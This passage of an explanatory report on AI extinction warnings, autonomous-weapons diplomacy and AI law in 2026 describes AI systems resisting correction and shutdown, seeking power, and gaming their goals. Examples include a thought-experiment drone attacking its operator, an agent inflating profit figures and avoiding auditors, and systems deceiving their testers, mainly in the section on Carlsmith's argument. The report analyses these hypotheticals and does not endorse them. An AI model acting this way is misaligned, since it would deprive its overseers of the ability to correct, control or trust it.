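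The press had quoted the colonel correctly. The error began when he described a hypothetical as if it had happened, and a professional society's account of his talk then looked like a good first-hand source. The story also appealed to editors because it had a weapon, a victim and a named colonel. Even in the version that spread, the operator's death was simulated, but readers could easily miss the word "simulated" and come away believing that a drone had killed an airman.

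The thought experiment is still a reasonable argument, and it makes the same point as the game-playing agent that went to the coin's old position. If the Air Force had run the simulation, the result would have shown that one way of training a drone leads it to attack its operator. The story is much weaker evidence, because the same person thought up both the scoring rule and the drone's response to it. It shows only that an experienced officer could imagine such an attack.

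### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities from huge amounts of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

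Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee who leads alignment research there, backed him up within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

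Hubinger then clarified that the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Coxon drew the same distinction when he spoke to CNN. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he said there was no risk of extinction "right now" and that the worst current models could do was probably to hack into something and damage infrastructure. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

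Before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma also left Anthropic with a public warning. Sharma, who had built its safeguards research team, left in February and wrote that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises, according to TheWrap. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* points out that the new development in September was a current employee estimating the odds of extinction. The same article cites a BBC report that Hubinger's first post had more than 10 million views.

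The reporting was better than in the case of the drone. The quotations were real, the speakers stood by them, and several outlets included Hubinger's clarification. The headlines generally left it out. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, led with Coxon's most alarming phrases. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* opens with "Artificial intelligence could kill off humanity within the decade," a sentence that, according to the article, many people will have read in some form that week. Hubinger and Coxon were talking about a system that did not exist yet, but a reader could easily take the sentence to be about the chatbot on their phone.

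Some coverage also changed smaller details. Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article on a campaign website, gave Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10%. In the introduction to an interview, NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) called Coxon a safety researcher, but his job had been to make models more capable. That job put him in a good position to know how quickly models were improving and what his colleagues said in private, but it gave him no special knowledge of whether the alignment problem can be solved.

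Some informed people stated an opinion that week. Their posts contained no new experiment and no calculation to support the 10%. It was reasonable to report them, just as it would be reasonable to report that an aircraft engineer refused to fly in his company's planes. In both cases, the next step would be to examine the technology itself.

The executives mostly agreed with Coxon's warning, though companies usually contest such accusations. International Business Times reported that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, but TechCentral.ie quotes the company as saying that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that AI companies were moving dangerously fast. He and his co-founder Jared Kaplan supported slowing the most advanced work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's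 chief scientist, called that month for "extreme caution" and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. In an open letter, 1,300 people at AI firms asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

This caution looked less convincing alongside a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government institute that tests advanced AI. The company declined to comment on that as well.

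### Are the warnings marketing?

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, the guest in the NPR interview, argued that talk of existential risk makes AI seem so powerful that it will revolutionise everything, which helps companies in search of immense investment. (NPR told its listeners that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.)

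Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", self-promotion presented as self-criticism, and says journalists repeat the round numbers without asking for evidence. The Indian Express column *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* objects to the industry's vocabulary. It argues that when the industry describes the software that attacked the website Hugging Face in July as "agents" exchanging "messages", people imagine a humanlike mind and overestimate what the product can do.

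The evidence is against the charge that the speakers don't believe what they say. Coxon had just given up his job, and he denied in advance that this was a marketing stunt. He said that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. It's also hard to see how saying that a company has no plan for controlling its future product would attract buyers. Hall herself seemed to agree, since in the same interview she asked why anyone would want to say such a thing and pleaded with investors not to put money into the company.

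Dekeyser's argument is harder to answer, because a warning can be sincere and still be good for business. But this is little evidence of whether the warning is true. Firms that sell burglar alarms profit when people fear burglary, but people can check the crime figures to see whether the fear is justified. No comparable figures exist for AI, so people judge the speaker instead. The companies can't have invented the fear, since it goes back to Turing.

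There are better reasons to doubt the insiders' judgement. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Jones lists failed technology industry forecasts, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Most of these were boasts, and people who exaggerate the benefits of their work don't necessarily exaggerate its dangers. But both the boasts and the warnings assume that the technology will soon become enormously powerful, so someone who has been too optimistic about progress may also be wrong about when the danger will arrive.

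Jones goes too far in claiming there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported "early signs of potential acceleration" in its August risk assessment, although this is the company's account of itself.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from what the companies do. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, describes a dilemma for the industry's leaders. They have to call AI transformative to raise capital, but if it is, private companies are hardly the right ones to guide it. He says they respond by talking endlessly about risk, setting up ethics centres and safety projects, and keeping anyone from passing binding rules. The article in TechCentral.ie mentions that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had recently taken part in a meeting of technology ministers at which the US government promoted a "hands off" approach to regulation.

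Attending a meeting is weak evidence of what someone wants from it, and the September letter did ask for government action. Yet a company invites suspicion when it says its product might kill everyone and then keeps a new model from a government tester. Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thinks the companies are irresponsible and the danger is real, so evidence of irresponsible conduct does not count against the danger. If anything, it should make people who believe the warnings more worried.

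### Are they a distraction?

The complaint that existential risk distracts from other AI harms predates the events of 2026. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that he saw no evidence of an existential threat and pointed instead to prejudiced and inaccurate systems in policing, courts and job interviews. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence could draw regulators, researchers and the public away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Jecker (2024) similarly complains that existential risk grabs headlines.

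Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take the long-term danger of AI seriously but think that superintelligence receives too much attention while existing models urgently need regulation. Their colleague Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the AI business with the tobacco companies, which responded to evidence against cigarettes in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies put off regulation differently, by bringing up so many possible future risks that present ones are overlooked.

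The comparison with tobacco companies is limited because they claimed their product might be safe, while AI executives say theirs might be deadlier than most critics believe. Telling legislators this is risky for a company that hopes to avoid regulation.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, are often close to these critics in tone, but they focus on what the public gets in return for supporting AI. They argue that because the public funds and fuels AI, it should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risk.

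One reply is that people can deal with both present and future harms from AI. Time compares them with air pollution and climate change. A coal-fired power station makes people ill today and warms the planet for decades, and the illness is no reason to ignore the warming. Similarly, a rule requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their models could help with both biased decisions and dangerous capabilities. The comparison works less well where remedies compete. A small regulator might have to choose between employing someone to investigate recruitment software and someone to test AI systems for loss of control.

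News counts from 2022 to 2024 suggest that extinction did not crowd out other harms. It appeared in 7.2% of the articles on harmful effects, against 50.6% for societal risks, even though the period includes the 2023 statement and the publicity it received. Dekeyser's examples of neglected harms were data centres' use of water and their effect on household bills, and environmental risks did get little coverage, appearing in just 1.9% of articles. But extinction appeared in too few articles itself to be a likely main reason for that neglect. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments also count against the claim of crowding out, but neither the experiments nor the news counts can test Mulgan and Kayser-Bril's claim, which concerns politicians more than readers.

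### Whether the coverage lasted

Commentators were still responding to the September warnings in October. Jones published on the 8th and Mittelstadt and Wachter on the 20th, six weeks after Coxon resigned. In November the treaty conference in Geneva led reporters to write about AI and killing again, but they covered autonomous weapons rather than extinction.

It is unclear how much attention extinction itself still received in November and early December, because the counts by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024. A handful of individual articles could not replace those counts, since they would show only that somebody was still writing about the subject.

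## What governments have done

Governments can respond to a danger with binding law, voluntary commitments or talks. Binding law is the best evidence that they take the danger seriously, because a state that joins a weapons treaty gives up arms it might want, and a company that breaks a statute can face a fine. Breaking a voluntary commitment damages only reputation, and talks require almost nothing of those who take part. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 12 years and still have not agreed on a treaty.

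### How one country can stop a treaty

Most of that talk took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Nobody has to vote in favour of a proposal, but a single objection can stop it, so whatever passes has to be acceptable to the least willing state in the room. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a report in the Guardian, the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up explosives after a war.)

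The parties to the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They later handed the subject to a group of governmental experts, which the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up (United Nations, 2025). At the next of these five-yearly conferences, in 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the states sent the subject back to the experts. The states could agree only to recognise some principles from 2019, under which international law applies to these weapons and people remain responsible for their use. Campaigners called the CCW a dead end and suggested that willing states make a treaty by themselves and then put pressure on the rest, which had largely worked for anti-personnel mines.

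In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding political declaration. Leaving this open allowed states that disagreed about it to keep working together.

### The experts' report and the October vote

The experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records him presenting it at a preparatory meeting the following week. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

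Austria was less pleased. Its delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations, which he did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites an earlier report that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. If that is right, the experts kept a general duty of human control but lost one of the clearest ways to tell whether an army was meeting it.

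The states also disagreed about what should happen next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and said another round of deliberation would not settle anything. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could make it easier to respect the laws of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Britain and China each asked for a new mandate that all or nearly all states could accept.

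Meanwhile, support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for them, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early October 2026, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted the work done in one year, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

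On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. A couple of weeks after the vote, North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system.

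The 163 votes in favor, which supporters like to cite, were an impressive share, about 92% of the votes and abstentions. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and earlier ones also passed by large majorities. The committee's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023, passed by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly then voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

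About as many states support the current resolution as supported the one in 2023, but its demand is considerably stronger, since the 2023 resolution mostly asked the Secretary-General to collect views. The opposition has also become more powerful. In 2023 the opponents were Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. Israel and North Korea only abstained, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The American shift extends beyond autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the United States and Russia also opposed two broader resolutions on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes these as efforts to understand the consequences of military AI, especially in the nuclear field. Opposing such efforts is harder to excuse than opposing a treaty, which a government might have to obey.

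### What the conference decided on 21 November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for binding rules and asked the delegates to move towards negotiating them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had just called for the same and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations.

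After an all-night session, the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. Yeni Şafak reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one asks for the instrument itself. It leaves a good deal open:

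- The instrument may turn out to be a treaty or a declaration without legal force.
- Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, so nobody has agreed on what to ban.
- The consensus rule still applies, and in 2028 one state could block a finished text as easily as it could block a mandate in 2026.

About 100 countries had supported binding measures. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Accounts differ on how the United States and Russia behaved. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and said the American delegates had been looking for wording everyone could accept. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, presents the two countries as equally opposed to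 a binding agreement. A Swissinfo article quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out the United States among those against a negotiating mandate. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed both countries, but mainly Russia for that week's obstruction.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some describe tactics and others describe positions. The Americans probably worked hard for a compromise while insisting that it be non-binding. Russia seems to have both objected to the substance and wasted time. It was also in a procedural dispute over keeping the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference, so some of its stalling may have had little to do with autonomous weapons.

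According to the Guardian, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet in the same report, European and NATO states expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, and France had joined 50 countries in October in calling human control urgent. Perhaps these governments would accept a treaty if everyone else did but would rather do without one. One European diplomat said there had been no real political will to regulate the weapons, or none that matched the urgency.

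Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. She said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The Swiss foreign ministry was also pleased, though Switzerland had chaired the conference and so had reason to present it as a success. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Its paper before the conference, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, had urged states to start negotiating a protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who helped to bring about the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

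The critics have the better case. The parties have discussed the subject for 12 years, and armies are already using some of these weapons. Another two years might be reasonable if the states had agreed to produce a law, but they agreed only to find out whether they want one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fiercest US dispute about autonomous weapons in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which supplied it with the AI model Claude. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's stricter terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

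Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to back down. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before. He objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, and that a private company should not tell it what it could lawfully do.

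About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may set limits of this kind.

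If the Pentagon really had no interest in the two forbidden uses, Anthropic's terms didn't prevent anything it wanted to do at the time. It was fighting over who sets the limits, and its position was much like Russia's in Geneva, that the state should decide for itself. A company's terms of use are a weak safeguard, because a customer who dislikes them can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did within hours.

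### Promises and duties on loss of control

Governments have negotiated less over the risk of losing control of AI than over autonomous weapons, but they have passed more laws about it, mostly below the federal level in the United States.

President Trump has been the most prominent sceptic. He has called warnings about AI a hoax, and in September he said, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Yet the same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

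The accord still has some value, because an outside auditor may find problems that a company has missed or hidden, and a company that dismissed its auditor would have to explain why. But the companies can leave whenever their promises become expensive to keep, which is when the promises would matter most. Trump's signature also does not show that he has come to believe the warnings, since a president who wants to avoid legislation has good reason to prefer a voluntary accord.

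Six days earlier, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The briefing created no obligations. The Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose them on every member state, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution. This is a slightly milder version of the problem in the CCW, where any member can block a decision.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by banning superintelligence. Of the official proposals, it most directly addresses the fear of extinction. It would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to become law. Such a law is also hard to draft, because it has to forbid something nobody has built. Regulators would need to recognise superintelligence before it was finished, presumably by measuring computing power or testing for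 particular abilities. For now the bill is evidence that two members of Congress take the danger seriously, but not much evidence that the government as a whole does.

The laws already in force require less. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It explicitly counts a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and the voluntary code that helps them comply lists loss of control among those risks.

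Some lawmakers have therefore taken loss of control seriously, despite the common complaint that no law does so. But these laws mostly require companies to write down their precautions and report when something goes wrong. They don't ban building a system that its makers cannot control, and a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The federal government has been more inclined to weaken the state laws than to copy them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

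### The harms that get real bans

Legislators have been much firmer about some nearer harms. They have prohibited specific acts, which laws on advanced AI models rarely do. From 2 December 2026, the European Union bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

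| Measure | Feared harm | Kind of action | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Talk | Nothing; it calls for negotiations |
| CCW decision, November 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Talk, with a deadline | States elaborate an instrument of undecided legal force |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Loss of control and other dangers of advanced AI | Voluntary commitment | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |
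| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence | Proposed law | Nothing unless enacted; it would ban superintelligence |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Binding law | Published precautions, incident reports |
| EU ban, December 2026 | Sexual images made without consent or depicting children | Binding law | An outright ban |

Governments can pass a weak or late law against a harm they fully believe in, so the table doesn't show that they believe in the harm from abuse imagery but not in the danger of killer machines. The law that introduced the European ban also postponed the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, which covers uses such as sorting job applications. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into some products. Hardly any European politician denies that software can discriminate against job applicants,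 but they still delayed the rules.

Abuse imagery is also unusually easy to legislate against. The victims are identifiable, the forbidden act is fairly simple to describe, no respectable industry depends on it, and a country that bans it is at no military disadvantage to neighbours that don't. None of this is true of autonomous weapons or superintelligence.

### Does weak law mean disbelief?

Weak law on autonomous weapons could be a sign that states believe the weapons are dangerous. Suppose that two rival states both believe this and would prefer a world without the weapons, but each fears that the other will cheat and that an army without them will lose to an army that has them. Both will then build the weapons and refuse to sign any agreement. The more capable they believe the weapons are, the more they will fear being without them.

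Rivalry seems to explain some of the resistance to new rules, since the opponents include states that are at war or heavily armed against a neighbour. But the United States told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control that same week, so rivals can at least talk about it. Rivalry also can't explain all of the resistance, because some governments give a different reason. Russia, for example, says that existing law is enough and that the weapons may even be humane. That could be a pretext, but if it is sincere, Russia doesn't believe new rules are needed.

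Because the parties decide by consensus, the November outcome is a poor measure of what most governments think. Around 100 of the 128 parties wanted binding measures and did not get them, though their numbers would easily have met a two-thirds threshold.

But those 100 states don't need the CCW. They could write their own treaty next year without Russia or the United States, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners have been suggesting this since at least 2021. Because the states are still waiting, the majority may not consider the matter urgent.

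The majority's hesitation casts only some doubt on its convictions, because a treaty without the leading producers would not restrict most of the dangerous weapons. Some supporters probably think a weak agreement that includes the United States and Russia is better than a strong one without them. The mine treaty suggests otherwise, since it made mines disreputable even among countries that never joined. But mines were an old weapon that many armies could do without, whereas generals expect autonomous weapons to decide future wars. If the experts return in 2028 with a non-binding declaration, the majority will have no reason left to wait, and its response will be better evidence of its convictions than any vote so far.

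Lobbying matters more for laws on AI companies than for treaties on weapons. In 2025, AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state rules. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of its chief targets. The threat of such spending may lead legislators to vote against rules they privately think sensible. It can also lead them to pass weak laws instead of none, which would fit the emphasis on paperwork in California and New York.

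Trump, the most powerful politician involved, has said he does not believe AI will cause human extinction, so there is less need to infer his view from the law. His disbelief seems sincere, and it makes a federal ban on superintelligence very unlikely while he is president. But this is one man's opinion, and it has such an effect because a president can block legislation. Most American adults want limits on AI, so the lack of a federal law is a poor guide to their beliefs, just as the Geneva decision is a poor guide to the beliefs of the 100 states that wanted more.

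## The argument that AI could kill everyone, and the objections

Nobody has seen an AI system come close to wiping out humanity, so the argument that one could is mostly about future events. The usual version has five steps. Companies build AI systems that plan well and outdo people at work that brings power, such as science, business and persuasion. The companies have strong reasons to use these systems and to give them access to money and computers. Some of the systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend. Those systems resist correction. In the end, people can't stop them.

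### Why a machine would resist correction

The fourth step doesn't require a survival instinct, though it sounds the most like science fiction. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to raise profits, but the agent has learned the wrong aim in training, like the game-playing agent that went to the coin's old spot. It tries to raise the profit figure in the accounts, whether or not the money exists. It could raise that figure further if it had more access to the company's systems and no auditor corrected its entries, but it couldn't raise it at all after someone switched it off. Almost any other aim would give it the same reasons to gain power and avoid correction.

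Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls these instrumental incentives, because power is a means to whatever else the agent is pursuing. He compares such an agent with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, while a misaligned agent could work against the people trying to contain it and might plan better than they do.

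The argument applies best to agents that plan far ahead and understand who could interfere with them. An AI that only aims to finish a spreadsheet by the end of the day has little to gain from taking over a data centre. But companies may well want agents that plan far ahead, because they could run a project for months with little supervision.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He estimated the chances by 2070, a date he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to find out whether the premises were right.

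| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
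| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in this way and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He was least sure about the third premise. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets. Penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot with that, and ordinary tests should catch many of the remaining problems unless the system deceives its testers. But a company might overestimate its control over a very profitable system, or use it despite the risk because a competitor would.

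The fourth premise holds only if people ignore or mishandle the warnings that smaller failures would probably give them. Carlsmith expected such warnings, but he was pessimistic about international cooperation and thought that the least responsible developers would put pressure on the rest. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and damage on that scale would not come close to ending human control. But a world that had already let AI systems do that much damage would be in a poor position to stop them.

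Carlsmith gives a 5% probability that people permanently lose power over their future. This could happen with billions of people still alive, so 5% isn't his probability that everyone dies.

### How much the answer depends on the middle steps

A pessimist who accepts Carlsmith's figures for the first, second and sixth premises but puts the third, fourth and fifth at 80% each raises the product to about 25%. An optimist who instead puts those three at 10% each gets about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Their answers differ by a factor of 512 because they differ by a factor of eight on each of three premises, and those factors multiply.

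Errors in the three figures will tend to go in the same direction rather than cancel out, because someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align will probably also expect failures in use to be common and hard to contain. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high figures for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. The calculation can therefore show where two people disagree, but it can't establish what the risk is.

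One objection is that chains like this make the risk look smaller than it is. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps lowers the total probability. Ten steps at 90% each, for example, multiply to about 35%. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to the longer version.

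A chain of premises also leaves out routes to the same outcome that skip a step. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. He would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't quite fit them, and he doesn't count catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. If some unrelated route also had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

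Other routes can only add to the total, so 5% is a lower bound if the figures for the premises are right. But those figures could easily be too high. Carlsmith gives two reasons to suspect this: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and the people he discusses the subject with most already worry about it.

### The stronger claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the far bolder claim that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Nate Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They expect sufficiently intelligent systems to develop goals that bring them into conflict with people,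 and they expect the AI to win easily.

The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, argues more simply that developers don't really know how to give an AI specific goals. So far, he says, they have added "superficial tendencies towards compliance" and relied on the systems being too stupid for mistakes to matter much. He argues that mistakes will matter more as the systems get smarter.

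If people build the systems Carlsmith describes and have strong incentives to do so, his estimates for the last four premises multiply to about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe would be nearly certain. Multiplying probabilities gives that result only with extreme confidence in every step, since even 95% on each of the last four comes to only 81%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these aren't really separate steps, because a system that is intelligent enough would get through all of them for the same reason.

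The critical review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book doesn't settle and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question matters a good deal because developers will have chances to learn from their failures if they go through many generations of slightly dangerous systems first, but not if the first serious failure involves a system that people can't stop.

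*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a policy paper from MIRI, is a little more cautious than the book. It calls the likelihood of extinction on the current path "unacceptably high" and argues for the ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. A much smaller probability than the book implies would justify this, just as even a 5% chance of a crash would keep most people off a plane.

### Whether AI could kill everyone if it tried

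In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The team didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if anybody survived.

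The team considered three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
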